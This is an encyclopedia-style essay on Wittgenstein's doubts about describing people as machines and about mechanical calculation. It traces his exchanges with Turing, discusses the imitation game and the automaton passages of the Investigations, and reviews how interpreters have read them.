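# Wittgenstein's objections to describing humans as machines and to the idea of mechanical computation

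## Wittgenstein, Turing and the idea of a machine

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge and wrote mainly about language, logic, mathematics and the mind. From 1933 until his death he kept returning to two ideas: that a human being might be a kind of machine, and that calculating is something a mechanism does, so that an adding machine and a child doing sums are doing the same thing. He distrusted both ideas, but his readers still dispute how far and on what grounds. Part of the dispute concerns Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work of 1936 laid the foundations of computer science. Turing knew Wittgenstein, sent him that work and argued with him in class.

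Wittgenstein, who objected to describing humans as machines, knew machinery well. At ten he reportedly built a working model of a sewing machine from wood and wire. He later studied engineering in Berlin and then aeronautics in Manchester, where he worked on a jet engine and a propeller before his interest in the foundations of mathematics led him to philosophy. While working in hospitals in London and Newcastle during the Second World War, he invented a device for recording pulse pressure in experiments on rats. Raleigh collects these details in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* and points out that machines also appear throughout Wittgenstein's philosophy, nearly always as models of the mind.

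The earliest example is the gramophone in Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He held there that a sentence is a picture of a possible fact, with its parts related to one another as the things in the fact are. The groove of a record, the printed score, the sound waves and the composer's musical thought share a structure in the same way, and a rule allows a musician to get from one to another. He thought that thought also had elements, which worked rather like words, and he was content to let psychologists find out what they were.

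By the early 1930s Wittgenstein no longer believed that this explained meaning. Many different rules could lead from the same marks to the same sounds, or to quite different ones, and something has to make one of those rules the right one. Adding machinery does not help, because if a player piano in bad repair hisses and bangs, we can call that a fault only if we already know what the paper roll is supposed to make it play. He later answered that signs get their meaning from what people do with them. In the *Blue Book*, notes dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34, he said that if we had to name "the life of the sign", we should have to say it was its use.

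### How he argues

The later Wittgenstein responds to the theory that people are machines with small imagined cases rather than a rival theory of the mind. In the best known of his cases, a builder has four words for four kinds of stone, and an assistant brings whichever stone the builder calls for. Wittgenstein called such cases language-games. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, stresses that he wanted them to clear the "mental mist" around ordinary talk by presenting a language so small that one can see everything its words do. The cases about machines work the same way. He describes a situation, often strange, and asks what we would say about it and what would entitle us to say it.

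The result is usually a grammatical remark, Wittgenstein's name for a statement about how we use words rather than a statement of fact that experience could refute. "One plays patience by oneself" is an example. Nobody discovered it by watching card players, and a patience game for four would be a different game, not an exception. Wittgenstein compared it with "Sensations are private", which sounds like a discovery about the mind. He was also interested in criteria, the grounds for applying a word that are part of its meaning. Groaning and holding one's jaw are criteria for "toothache".

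When Wittgenstein finds something wrong with the sentence "a machine thinks", he is commenting on how people use the word "think", not predicting that engineers will fail. This makes his position hard to refute by building things, which some readers consider a strength and others a defect. Usage changes, and a remark about how people used "think" in 1933 may not constrain how people use the word later. This is a fair objection, and it affects almost every case he describes.

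Wittgenstein examines two ideas that are easy to confuse because both involve the word "mechanical". Mechanism about the mind is the claim that human thinking is the operation of a machine. A person can reject it and still accept that long division is mechanical, in the sense that a clerk can do it by rote. Someone might also believe that people are machines but deny that a mechanism is enough for calculating. A stone that rolls downstairs and strikes twelve steps has not counted to twelve, because counting is something one can get right or wrong, and the stone can do neither. Rules, meanings and calculations set a standard by which what someone does is correct or incorrect, a feature philosophers call normativity.

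### Turing machines

Turing came to the subject from a problem in logic. The *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", is to find a general method of deciding whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) showed that no such method exists. To do that, he first needed an exact account of what a method is.

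His account describes the abstract device now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or carrying one symbol, and a scanner that handles one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table specifies whether the machine writes, erases, or moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Here is a complete table for a very small machine.

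| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move one square right | B |
| A | blank | write E | stop |
| B | stroke | move one square right | A |
| B | blank | write O | stop |

Suppose the tape carries three strokes in a row and the machine starts in state A at the leftmost. It scans a stroke, moves right and goes into state B. There it scans another stroke, moves right and returns to A. It scans the last stroke, moves right and goes into B again. The next square is blank, so it writes O and stops. On four strokes it would have written E. The machine sorts odd numbers from even ones and needs no memory beyond its state. The letters stand for "odd" and "even" only to someone who reads them that way, since the table contains nothing except marks, moves and changes of state.

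Machines with larger tables can do harder calculations. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the coded table of any other machine from its tape and does whatever that machine would do. It is the theoretical forerunner of the programmable computer.

Two later claims are based on this work. The older is the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, which says that whatever can be calculated by an effective method can be calculated by a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method by four conditions: the instructions are exact and finite in number; they give the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a human being could carry them out with only paper and pencil; and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is therefore about what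 rote calculation can do, and by "computer" Turing meant, in 1936, a person calculating with a pencil.

The computational theory of mind is the claim that thinking is computation on symbols or other representations in the brain. Its defenders mean this literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts first suggested in 1943 that something like a Turing machine might be a good model of the mind, and Hilary Putnam brought the theory into philosophy in 1967. Wittgenstein had died sixteen years earlier, and he did not write his remarks as a reply to the theory, though they may bear on it.

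The theory also does not follow from the Church-Turing thesis. Under the thesis, a machine can match anything a clerk does by rote, but this does not establish how the clerk does it, or whether a machine could match what the clerk does that is not rote.

### What passed between the two men

Before there were any Turing machines, Wittgenstein was asking whether a machine could think. He raises the question in the *Blue Book* and in the *Philosophical Grammar*, written at about the same time, so at least those passages cannot be replies to Turing. Wittgenstein may have influenced Turing, who was then an undergraduate at King's College, Cambridge. Floyd (2016), in *Chains of Life*, thinks it likely that Turing knew the *Blue Book* or its successor, the *Brown Book*.

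Turing submitted his paper on 28 May 1936. On 11 February 1937 he wrote to his mother from Princeton that he had already sent a copy to Wittgenstein, who was second on his list of recipients outside King's. (Floyd (2012), in the talk slides *Turing and Wittgenstein*, wrote that Turing's mother sent it.) Scholars later found an offprint among Wittgenstein's papers. The offprint doesn't show that Wittgenstein studied the paper, but better evidence follows soon after.

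In the summer of 1937 Wittgenstein and Turing were both back in Cambridge, where they met with Alister Watson to discuss recent proofs, including Turing's, of what formal systems cannot do. Watson, of King's College, was close to Wittgenstein and was writing an article on the foundations of mathematics. That August Wittgenstein began to draft his remarks on a machine that seems to contain all its future movements already. Floyd takes these remarks as a response to the summer's discussions. The dates are consistent with her reading, but she also notes that Wittgenstein had spoken of a machine as the expression of a rule in lectures as early as May 1930, so Turing cannot have given him the whole idea.

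Turing returned in 1939, taught a course on mathematical logic and regularly attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. The two argued at length, mostly about whether a contradiction in a system does any harm and how a calculation differs from an experiment. In the first lecture, Wittgenstein promised not to compete with the mathematicians by doing a calculation and saying "That's the result; not what Turing says it is". Lupacchini observes that nobody mentioned a Turing machine during the course.

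Wittgenstein's one direct comment on Turing's machines is in manuscript 135 and dates from 30 July 1947. *A sortable table of Wittgenstein's works and Nachlass*, from the Wittgenstein Archives at the University of Bergen, also dates the manuscript to that year. Wittgenstein wrote that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate". He then recast Turing's argument as a game and put Watson's name in brackets at the end, ten years after their discussions.

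In October 1950 the journal *Mind* published Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposes what is now called the Turing test. Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied with Wittgenstein, wrote to ask him whether the article was a leg-pull. In his letter to Malcolm of 1 December 1950, Wittgenstein confirmed that Turing had come to the 1939 lectures. He had not read the article, but he imagined it was no leg-pull. He died the following April, leaving no verdict on Turing's most famous argument about thinking machines.

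### The state of the texts

The *Tractatus* was the only book of philosophy Wittgenstein published. After his death, editors published everything he later wrote about machines: *Philosophical Investigations* in 1953, *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* in 1956, the *Blue and Brown Books* in 1958, and later *Zettel*, the *Philosophical Grammar* and *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. The published 1939 lectures are reconstructed from students' notes.

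These editors had a lot of material to choose from. Schulte estimates that between 1929 and 1932 alone Wittgenstein filled about 3,000 manuscript pages and dictated almost 1,100 pages of this material to a typist. He then cut, rearranged and rewrote for years. The editors' choices can change what a remark seems to be about. *Zettel*, for instance, includes the mathematical half of the 1947 entry but omits the sentence on Turing's machines just before it, so its readers would not know that the entry mentions Turing.

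The text of even the *Investigations*, the most finished of the later works, is not entirely secure. Peter Hacker and Joachim Schulte, who revised the 2009 edition of *Philosophical Investigations*, demoted the old "Part II" to a separate fragment and warn readers that it is work in progress. The typescript for this fragment, which includes the much-quoted line about having "an attitude towards a soul", is lost. They also restored a correction in section 85, which concerns rules and signposts. In earlier editions, Wittgenstein claims that a signpost leaves no room for doubt, but in a surviving typescript he had crossed out a *k*, which changed the sentence to mean that it does leave room.

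His manner of writing causes as much trouble as the manuscripts. In the later books, a sentence may express his own view, a temptation he wants to examine, or an objection from an imagined opponent, and quotation marks do not always show which. He knew how badly a paraphrase could misrepresent a view. In a 1933 letter to the editor of *Mind*, he declared his "alarm" at another philosopher's account of his current views.

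### Attack or borrowing?

The record is so thin that interpreters have reached opposite conclusions about what Wittgenstein was doing with Turing's work. Shanker (2002), in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*, thinks Wittgenstein was attacking Turing's mechanist interpretation of his mathematics rather than the mathematics itself, and in particular the step from what a machine can compute to what a human calculator is. Shanker points to a 1947 lecture in which, on his reading, Turing treated mechanism as a consequence of the 1936 results. Ray Monk, Wittgenstein's biographer, likewise describes the two men as opponents, with Wittgenstein making propaganda against Turing's whole way of thinking.

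Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, rejects this account of the two as enemies. She argues that each learned from the other, that their exchange concerned the nature of logic more than the philosophy of mind, and that Turing was never the crude mechanist he is often made out to be. In a paper of 1944–45, Turing credited Wittgenstein's lectures with suggesting one of its principles and took the blame for its shortcomings himself. Influence on Wittgenstein is harder to establish. Floyd proposes that reading Turing helped him find the form of the *Investigations*, a large claim to base on an offprint, a summer of conversation and a series of dates. In another essay, *Wittgenstein and Turing*, she calls her account a "Just-So story", meant as a plausible reconstruction.

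Shanker's reading also has gaps. He concedes that the 1939 lectures contain no overt discussion of Turing's mechanism, although Turing attended them and one would expect an attack to appear there. Both sides quote the 1947 sentence, and each may be right about a different idea. Wittgenstein could have admired Turing's account of calculating by rote and still thought it confused to conclude that the person calculating is a machine.

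## Can a machine think or have toothache?

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein presents the question whether a machine could think as someone else's objection, just after proposing that thinking is "essentially the activity of operating with signs". On this view, a person who works out a sum on paper is thinking with the hand, and a person who talks a problem through is thinking with the mouth and larynx. When someone thinks by imagining signs or pictures, Wittgenstein writes, "I can give you no agent that thinks". People may say that the mind does the thinking, but he thinks this is a metaphor, because the mind is not an agent in the way the writing hand is.

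He hoped this would loosen the idea that real thinking is a hidden process behind the writing and talking. He saw that it also had an awkward consequence. Machines can print signs, and in a remark from the *Philosophical Grammar* that Raleigh quotes, he asks why a machine shouldn't think if thinking "consists only in writing or speaking". So in the *Blue Book* an opponent protests that thinking is a private experience, an event in consciousness and nothing material, and expresses this by asking, "Could a machine think?"

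Wittgenstein responds to the question of whether a machine can think by asking whether a machine can have toothache. Most people will want to say that it can't, and he asks whether they mean that "all our past experience has shown that a machine never had toothache". Plainly, nobody has examined machines to find this out. He concludes that "the impossibility of which you speak is a logical one" and doesn't return to the subject for some time.

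The difficulty with saying that a machine has toothache is that we do not know what it would mean for a machine to be the one in pain. Its lack of teeth is not the problem. Later in the same notes, Wittgenstein imagines a man who feels a pain in what he takes to be his left hand but, when asked to touch the sore place, looks round and finds that he is touching his neighbour's hand. Wittgenstein thinks we could even describe cases of a person having a pain in a piece of furniture. We can follow these odd stories because there is still somebody whose pain it is.

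Wittgenstein returns to thinking machines when he discusses the view that minds appear once animal bodies become complex enough. He grants that there seems to be some truth in this, since amoebas don't talk and we do. But the view leads people to ask whether a machine could think, and he says their trouble is that "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical", not that we don't yet know of a machine that could do the job. A hundred years earlier someone might have asked, "Can a machine liquefy a gas?", and engineers could have tried it to find out. Asking whether a machine thinks is more like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. He adds a foolish way of pursuing that question: what colour could it be, when it has none of the colours known to us?

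This may not be a flat denial that machines could think, since Wittgenstein writes "seems" and is in the middle of diagnosing a puzzle, which he soon blames on "our way of expression". Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, consider the plain reading, on which conceptual analysis settles whether a machine can think and science settles whether a machine can liquefy a gas. They also offer a subtler reading, on which Wittgenstein wants to know why the first question bewitches us and the second doesn't.

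The subtler reading fits Wittgenstein's treatment, elsewhere in the *Blue Book*, of a water diviner who claims to feel in his hands that there is water three feet down. Wittgenstein says we don't yet understand this claim, but he doesn't call it nonsense. If the diviner had learnt to match his feelings to depths by digging, he says, we would have no difficulty understanding him. If we treat "a machine thinks" the same way, the phrase still needs a use, and someone might give it one.

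### The argument step by step

By 1945, when he had finished the first part of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein had replaced the comparison with the number 3 with a rule about which things we can describe in such words. In section 360, someone exclaims that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein answers that this is not an empirical statement, because we say that something thinks only if it is "a human being and what is like one". Section 281 applies the same rule to sensations, and also to words such as "blind", "deaf" and "unconscious". These words apply only to a living human being or what behaves like one, so a lamp-post is not unconscious in the way that a man who has fainted is.

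With the *Blue Book* passages added, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. People who say that a machine can't think or have toothache are not reporting what anyone has found out about machines.
2. A "can't" that reports no experience expresses a rule for using a word.
3. The rule for "thinks", "sees" and "is in pain" is that we say these things of human beings and of whatever is like them.
4. Machines are not like human beings in the way the rule requires.
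5. So "a machine thinks" is not a false statement. Nobody has given it a use.

Wittgenstein never set the argument out in this form, and he never quite states step 4.

Turing disputes step 1 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he discusses people who insist that no machine will ever be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thinks most of them are generalising from the thousands of machines they have met, all ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and hardly able to vary its behaviour. This explanation is plausible for much of his list but less so for Wittgenstein's example of toothache, because nobody becomes confident that tractors have no toothache by examining many tractors. The word "think" may be closer to Turing's examples than to Wittgenstein's.

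Step 2 leaves out another possibility. Someone might say that a machine can't have toothache because toothache requires nerves. This is a theory about what produces pain, and it might be wrong, unlike a rule of language, and it isn't a tally of machines either. Wittgenstein knew that some uses of "can't" are empirical, and gave the example that an iron nail can't scratch glass. He could ask how we would find out whether a creature without nerves was in pain, and the answer would have to mention how it behaves. That leads to step 3, but it doesn't prove that the original "can't" was grammatical.

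Wittgenstein rejects the most tempting way round step 3, which is to start from one's own case and say that a stove in pain has the same thing I have had when in pain. He compares this with explaining "It's 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun then has the same time as we have at five. We know what "the same time" means here, but we have no way of telling the time on the sun, and repeating "the same" does not supply one. This is one of his better arguments, because it puts the burden on the person who talks about the stove to explain when it would be in pain and when it wouldn't.

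Wittgenstein himself lists exceptions to the rule in step 3. In fairy tales pots see and hear, children say that their dolls are in pain, and people say that spirits think. He calls the use with dolls secondary, meaning that it depends on the ordinary one. To show this, he asks us to imagine people who pitied only dolls. He compares them to children in a tribe without railways who have learnt from others to play at trains. These children could play the game, but it would not make the same sense to them as it does to us.

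Wittgenstein denies that his rule reduces pain to groaning and writhing, as some readers suspect it does. When his imagined critic asks him to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it, he answers, "What greater difference could there be?" His rule concerns where the question of pain can arise, and where it does arise, a person may still be pretending to be in pain.

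Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Whether machines behave like human beings depends on what machines people have built, so the step is not a grammatical remark. The comparison with the number 3 fails here too, because we can easily describe a machine that becomes more and more like a person, but nothing could bring a number closer to being green. Section 284 suggests that Wittgenstein saw the difference. He writes that if we look at a stone and try to imagine it having a sensation, we feel that one "might as well ascribe it to a number". When we then look at a wriggling fly, "at once these difficulties vanish". A fly cannot talk and has little in common with us except that it struggles. If struggling is enough for us to begin to speak of pain, the standard for pain is fairly low, and an engineer might build something that met it.

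The conclusion therefore holds only for as long as step 4 does. In 1933 that hardly mattered.

### What counts as being like a human being

Most of the disagreement among interpreters is about how much likeness Wittgenstein required, and likeness in what.

In *Men, minds and machines* (1990), Peter Hacker takes the strict view that a wide range of words apply literally or primarily only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. He says that a machine is a body but does not have a body as a living creature does, and that the machine and its parts have the purposes somebody designed them for. He puts the verbs in quotation marks when he mentions machines that "beat" chess masters and computers that "calculate".

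Nyiri's *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes Stuart Shanker's still stricter view that computers do not even lack consciousness, because the concept "simply cannot be applied to a machine". On this view, no advance in engineering could affect the question.

Proudfoot and Copeland once gave a similar account in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*. On their reading, Wittgenstein tied the criteria for mental states to how human beings happen to look and act, and he held that anything that thinks must also do things other than think. They took him to believe that machines don't resemble us in any relevant way. It follows that nobody could justify saying that a machine has a mind, whereas saying that another person has one needs no justification.

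The more open readings begin from the same sentences. Raleigh connects section 360 with section 207, where Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to be talking but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, so we should not call what they have a language. Raleigh takes the pattern that joins speech to action to be what matters, and an inorganic machine might show that pattern richly enough to count as thinking. Section 359 gives this reading some support. Asked whether a machine could think, Wittgenstein points there to the human body, which "surely comes as close as possible to being such a machine".

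Nyiri adds a manuscript remark of 5 February 1931, almost three years before the *Blue Book*. Wittgenstein writes that he can clearly imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a human being in pain. He then corrects this to say that he can call another person, meaning that person's body, a machine that has pains, and his own body just as well. Nyiri admits that in the *Investigations* Wittgenstein still treats ascribing thought to machines as a confusion, but he stresses the end of section 360, where Wittgenstein tells us to look at the word "to think" as a tool. People put tools to new uses, so Nyiri would expect the meaning of the word to shift if computers came to do what requires intelligence in people and we began to treat them differently.

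He also cites the philosopher Otto Neumaier, who thinks that Wittgenstein does not argue for the possibility of artificial intelligence but leaves it open, on the condition that our form of life changes radically. "Form of life" is Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use.

Diane Proudfoot now rejects the view that Wittgenstein opposed the idea of thinking machines. Her chapter *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI: Myth Versus Reality* (2025), in a volume edited by Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, disputes two myths. The first, common among philosophers generally, is that Wittgenstein and Turing were both behaviourists. The second, which Wittgenstein's admirers tend to prefer, is that he was not a behaviourist and belongs with the famous opponents of artificial intelligence. She begins her case with the early 1930s, when he was already describing "reading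 machines" and was willing to say that a player piano reads the holes in its paper roll. This shows that he did not object to every use of a mental verb with a machine as its subject, although reading a paper roll is very different from thinking.

The text supports the readings that leave the question open, though less strongly than their defenders suggest. In section 281 Wittgenstein explains "resembles" in brackets as "behaves like", and sets no condition on what a thing is made of or who designed it. Shanker's "cannot" follows only if one adds the prediction that no machine will ever behave like a living human being. Still, the sentence includes the word "living", and Hacker is entitled to rely on it.

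The likeness must also go well beyond producing words. In section 344 Wittgenstein remarks that we do not say that a parrot or a gramophone talks to itself, though both produce words. In section 361 he imagines someone claiming that a chair is thinking to itself. We would want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for instance whether its head is at the top of the back. These remarks suggest that a robot that moved about and dealt with people would have a better claim to think than a machine that only typed.

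### Turing's replacement

Turing begins with the question "Can machines think?" but refuses to answer it by studying what the words ordinarily mean. The answer would then have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he calls absurd. He replaces the question with a party game called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them questions, receives typed answers and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part.

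Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Livengood and Sytsma explain why Turing is not agreeing with Wittgenstein here, although he seems to be. Turing thought that a meaningless question could be replaced by a clear one close to it, but no clear question is close to "Has the number 3 a colour?" Turing's new question, about the imitation game, is also just like the question whether a machine can liquefy a gas, since one can answer either by building the machine and testing it.

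Turing's game lets the interrogator see only typed words. He designed it this way to draw a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by "dressing it up in such artificial flesh". Wittgenstein's examples in sections 281 to 284 count against drawing the line there, because a creature's movements are part of what gives us a use for words like "pain", and the game hides those movements.

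Nyiri quotes an earlier paper in which Turing describes another approach, a machine with television cameras, microphones and wheels that would "roam the countryside" and find things out for itself. Turing thought this was the sure way to produce a thinking machine, though it was not practical at the time.

Turing also relied on ordinary usage. He wanted to exclude people born in the usual way from his "machines", and then considered a person whom scientists had grown from a single skin cell. He wrote that this would be a great feat, but that we should not be inclined to call it "constructing a thinking machine". Wittgenstein could have made the same remark about how we use the word "machine".

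Turing's answer to the objection about private experience is less convincing. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replies that by this standard each person could be sure only of their own thinking, and that we avoid endless argument by following "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This reply works against someone who believes that other minds are hidden, but not against Wittgenstein, who didn't believe that we credit one another with thoughts out of politeness.

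Recent work has brought Turing's views closer to Wittgenstein's. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, points out that the imitation game tests the interrogator's reaction rather than the machine's behaviour. She relies on a version from 1948, in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of rules that a third person works through by hand. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself.

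Proudfoot compares this with a familiar account of colour, on which something is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. Similarly, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game where any question is allowed. If she is right, Turing made our reactions part of the concept of thinking, much as Wittgenstein did with pain and the fly. One large difference is that Turing's interrogator is guessing about something out of sight. Turing also thought that a person who found out a machine's rules would stop seeing it as intelligent, so for him intelligence depended partly on the observer's ignorance.

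### Would a new usage settle it?

Besides relying on the game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Livengood and Sytsma read Turing's joke about the Gallup poll as a dig at Wittgenstein, whose lectures Turing had attended, implying that if meaning is use, philosophy turns into opinion polling. They did not find the idea absurd, so they ran a poll. They recruited website visitors who were native English speakers, were aged 16 or over and had not taken a survey there before. Each person answered yes or no to one of three questions and explained the answer. On the next page, those asked about machines or computers said whether computers are machines, and the others said whether robots are machines.

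| Question | Answered yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine think? | 17 of 65 | 26.2% |
| Could a computer think? | 27 of 75 | 36.0% |
| Could a robot think? | 27 of 56 | 48.2% |

Nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines (138 of 140), and all 56 people in the robot group agreed that robots are. If robots are machines and a robot could think, then a machine could think. Yet only about a quarter of the people who saw the word "machine" said that a machine could think. Each group answered a different question, so no individual contradicted himself, but the choice of noun seems to have affected the answers.

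Livengood and Sytsma suggest that people may simply be more used to the words "computer" and "robot" in discussions of intelligence. A follower of Wittgenstein might add that "robot" suggests something with arms and a head. The evidence for either explanation is weak. Only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and a cautious correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017.

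The explanations people gave do more damage to step 1 of Wittgenstein's argument. Some said that thinking needs a brain and that machines don't have one. Others would not rule out machines thinking, because they had seen so many things happen that they once thought impossible. They were treating the question just like the one about liquefying a gas. Religion mattered too. In the "machine" group, 15 of the 36 least religious people said yes, compared with 2 of the other 29. Wittgenstein wrote as if "we" all use "can't" in the same way here, but these people used it in different ways.

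The figures do not support Turing's prediction either, since anyone who told this group that machines think could have expected many of them to disagree. But the survey predates today's chatbots, so it is a poor guide to what people would say now.

If usage has changed, or soon will, Wittgenstein could hardly object that the new usage is wrong, because he thought nothing behind our use of a word could make it wrong. He could still ask whether people were talking about the same thing. Livengood and Sytsma quote an exchange of this kind between him and Turing in the 1939 lectures. Turing protested that mathematicians do not invent what "analogous" means, since everyone already knows. Wittgenstein answered that if inventing a meaning were the whole problem, they could make the word mean "cushion". A new meaning has to be useful to people who have already had a certain training.

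By that test, the prediction in Turing's paper could come true without machines thinking. People may say "it's thinking" of a slow computer without being contradicted, but this alone wouldn't show that machines think, just as calling a river's outlet its mouth doesn't show that rivers eat. The rest of what we do with the word would have to change too. Wittgenstein remarks in section 286 that when a man has hurt his hand, we comfort the man, not the hand, and we look into his face. If people came to treat a machine in similar ways, and continued after learning how it worked, his argument would give no grounds for correcting them.

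Such a change would not explain why the question had ever seemed both urgent and absurd, which was his original puzzle. Livengood and Sytsma raise the same difficulty about Turing's game, arguing that people who find the idea of a thinking machine nonsensical will say that a machine could pass the test and still not think.

Shanker also feared that if we agree to call mechanical operations "thinking", people might in turn liken human beings to machines and deny that they are conscious or act freely. Nyiri answers him with the sociologist Sherry Turkle's work of the 1980s on children who were growing up with computers. The older children distinguished themselves from machines, saying that computers think but do not feel.

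Experiments on how adults talk about robots suggest a similar division. According to Livengood and Sytsma, people readily say that a simple robot sees but are generally unwilling to say that a robot with hard metal parts feels pain. When the experimenters described its hands as soft and fleshy, people became mildly willing to say so. The artificial flesh that Turing dismissed therefore affects what people say, at least about pain. Wittgenstein had used toothache to show what is odd about a thinking machine, but Turkle's children had already stopped treating thinking and toothache alike.

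## Seeing people as automata

Wittgenstein also reversed the comparison and asked whether someone could take the people around him to be machines. He calls such a machine an "automaton", meaning something that moves and perhaps talks like a living being but that we think of as having no feelings or thoughts. If an extra ingredient behind the behaviour made someone a person, we should be able to suppose that our neighbours lack it. Wittgenstein tries to suppose this in section 420 of the *Investigations*.

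Two odd exchanges lead up to Wittgenstein's attempt to see people as automata. In section 418 he asks whether his having consciousness is a fact of experience. People say that a man has consciousness and that a tree or a stone doesn't, so he asks what it would be like if things were otherwise. Human beings would not all be unconscious in the ordinary sense, as if they had fainted, but the speaker wants to say that he himself would not have consciousness "as I now in fact have it". In section 419 someone exclaims that the chief of a tribe must surely have consciousness. This is true and slightly comic, because nobody checks whether a man has consciousness before calling him a chief.

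### In the room and in the street

Wittgenstein begins section 420 by asking whether he can't imagine that the people around him are automata and lack consciousness, even though they behave as usual. When he tries this alone in his room, he sees people with "fixed looks (as in a trance)" going about their business, and he finds the idea perhaps a little uncanny.

Wittgenstein tries to imagine people who behave as usual but lack consciousness, and he pictures them with fixed looks, as if in a trance. People don't usually look like that, so he has had to change their faces to picture them without consciousness. He doesn't remark on this, but in *Zettel* he imagines a face with only five expressions, which jerks from one to the next, and asks whether its rigid smile would really be a smile. He thinks that perhaps he couldn't respond to it as one and it wouldn't make him smile himself. The people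 in the trance seem like automata because of the same stiffness, which the original supposition had ruled out.

Next, Wittgenstein tells the reader to keep hold of the idea in the middle of ordinary dealings with others, in the street for example. He suggests saying to yourself that the children over there are mere automata and that "all their liveliness is mere automatism". Children at play are very lively, so nothing in view fits the picture from the room. He predicts that either the words will become meaningless or you will produce in yourself "some kind of uncanny feeling". In the first case, you go on saying the sentence, but it no longer connects with anything in front of you. In the second, you only have a feeling, which is quite different from finding out that the children lack consciousness.

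Elizabeth Anscombe's translation has the words becoming "quite meaningless", whereas Hacker and Schulte's 2009 revision has "quite empty". The difference matters because "meaningless" suggests that the sentence has no sense, while a sentence can come to feel empty to someone, as a word does after fifty repetitions, and still be true.

Wittgenstein ends the section by comparing seeing people as automata with seeing one figure as "a limiting case or variant of another", such as the cross-pieces of a window as a swastika. He was interested in what philosophers now call seeing-as. The usual example is a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. When one switches from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit, the whole drawing looks different, although no line has moved. He called the duck and the rabbit aspects of the drawing.

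Seeing a window's cross-pieces as a swastika is much less natural than seeing either animal in the duck-rabbit. The cross-pieces form a plain cross, so one has to imagine that the hooks have shrunk to nothing, or use parts of the frame as hooks. Mathematicians similarly treat a point as a circle of radius zero. By analogy, a living person seen as an automaton would be an automaton whose typical features, the jerks and the blank stare, have all shrunk to nothing. One can see people this way for a moment, but only because one already knows from other cases what automata are like.

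Säätelä, in *Human Beings and Automatons*, reaches the same conclusion. We can see someone as an automaton only because we don't normally do so, and nobody can keep it up in daily life. He denies that our normal way of regarding people is a kind of seeing-as. Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, thinks that in a sense it is. He borrows the philosopher Stephen Mulhall's distinction between suddenly noticing a new aspect and steadily, unreflectingly seeing a picture of a rabbit as a rabbit. Techio argues that we see human beings as human in the steady way, without "taking" them for human, just as nobody at dinner takes the cutlery for cutlery.

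With that qualification, the two accounts of normal perception are close, but they differ over how secure that perception is. According to Techio, someone could go on seeing people as automata even in the street, because what a person sees depends partly on the connections he draws or fails to draw.

### An attitude rather than an opinion

In the fragment once known as Part II of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein starts from an ordinary remark, "I believe that he is suffering", and asks whether he also believes that the man isn't an automaton. He says he would be reluctant to use "believe" in both places. If he said that a friend isn't an automaton, someone who met the friend in ordinary circumstances could learn at most that the man always behaves like a human being, "and not occasionally like a machine". Wittgenstein concludes, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul", and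 says he is not "of the opinion" that his friend has one.

An attitude towards a soul is the way we respond to people as living, feeling beings before we form any opinion about whether they are. We answer when they speak and wince when they cut themselves. The phrase doesn't commit Wittgenstein to the view that people have an immaterial part. The German word *Seele* can mean "soul" or "mind", and in a late manuscript that Säätelä quotes, Wittgenstein remarks that one could also say "attitude toward a human". He also writes that the human body is "the best picture of the human soul". In a review of Jasmin Trächtler's book *Wittgensteins Grammatik des Fremdseelischen*, published under the same title, Weiberg (2024) explains that "body" here includes the face, gestures, speech and the surrounding situation.

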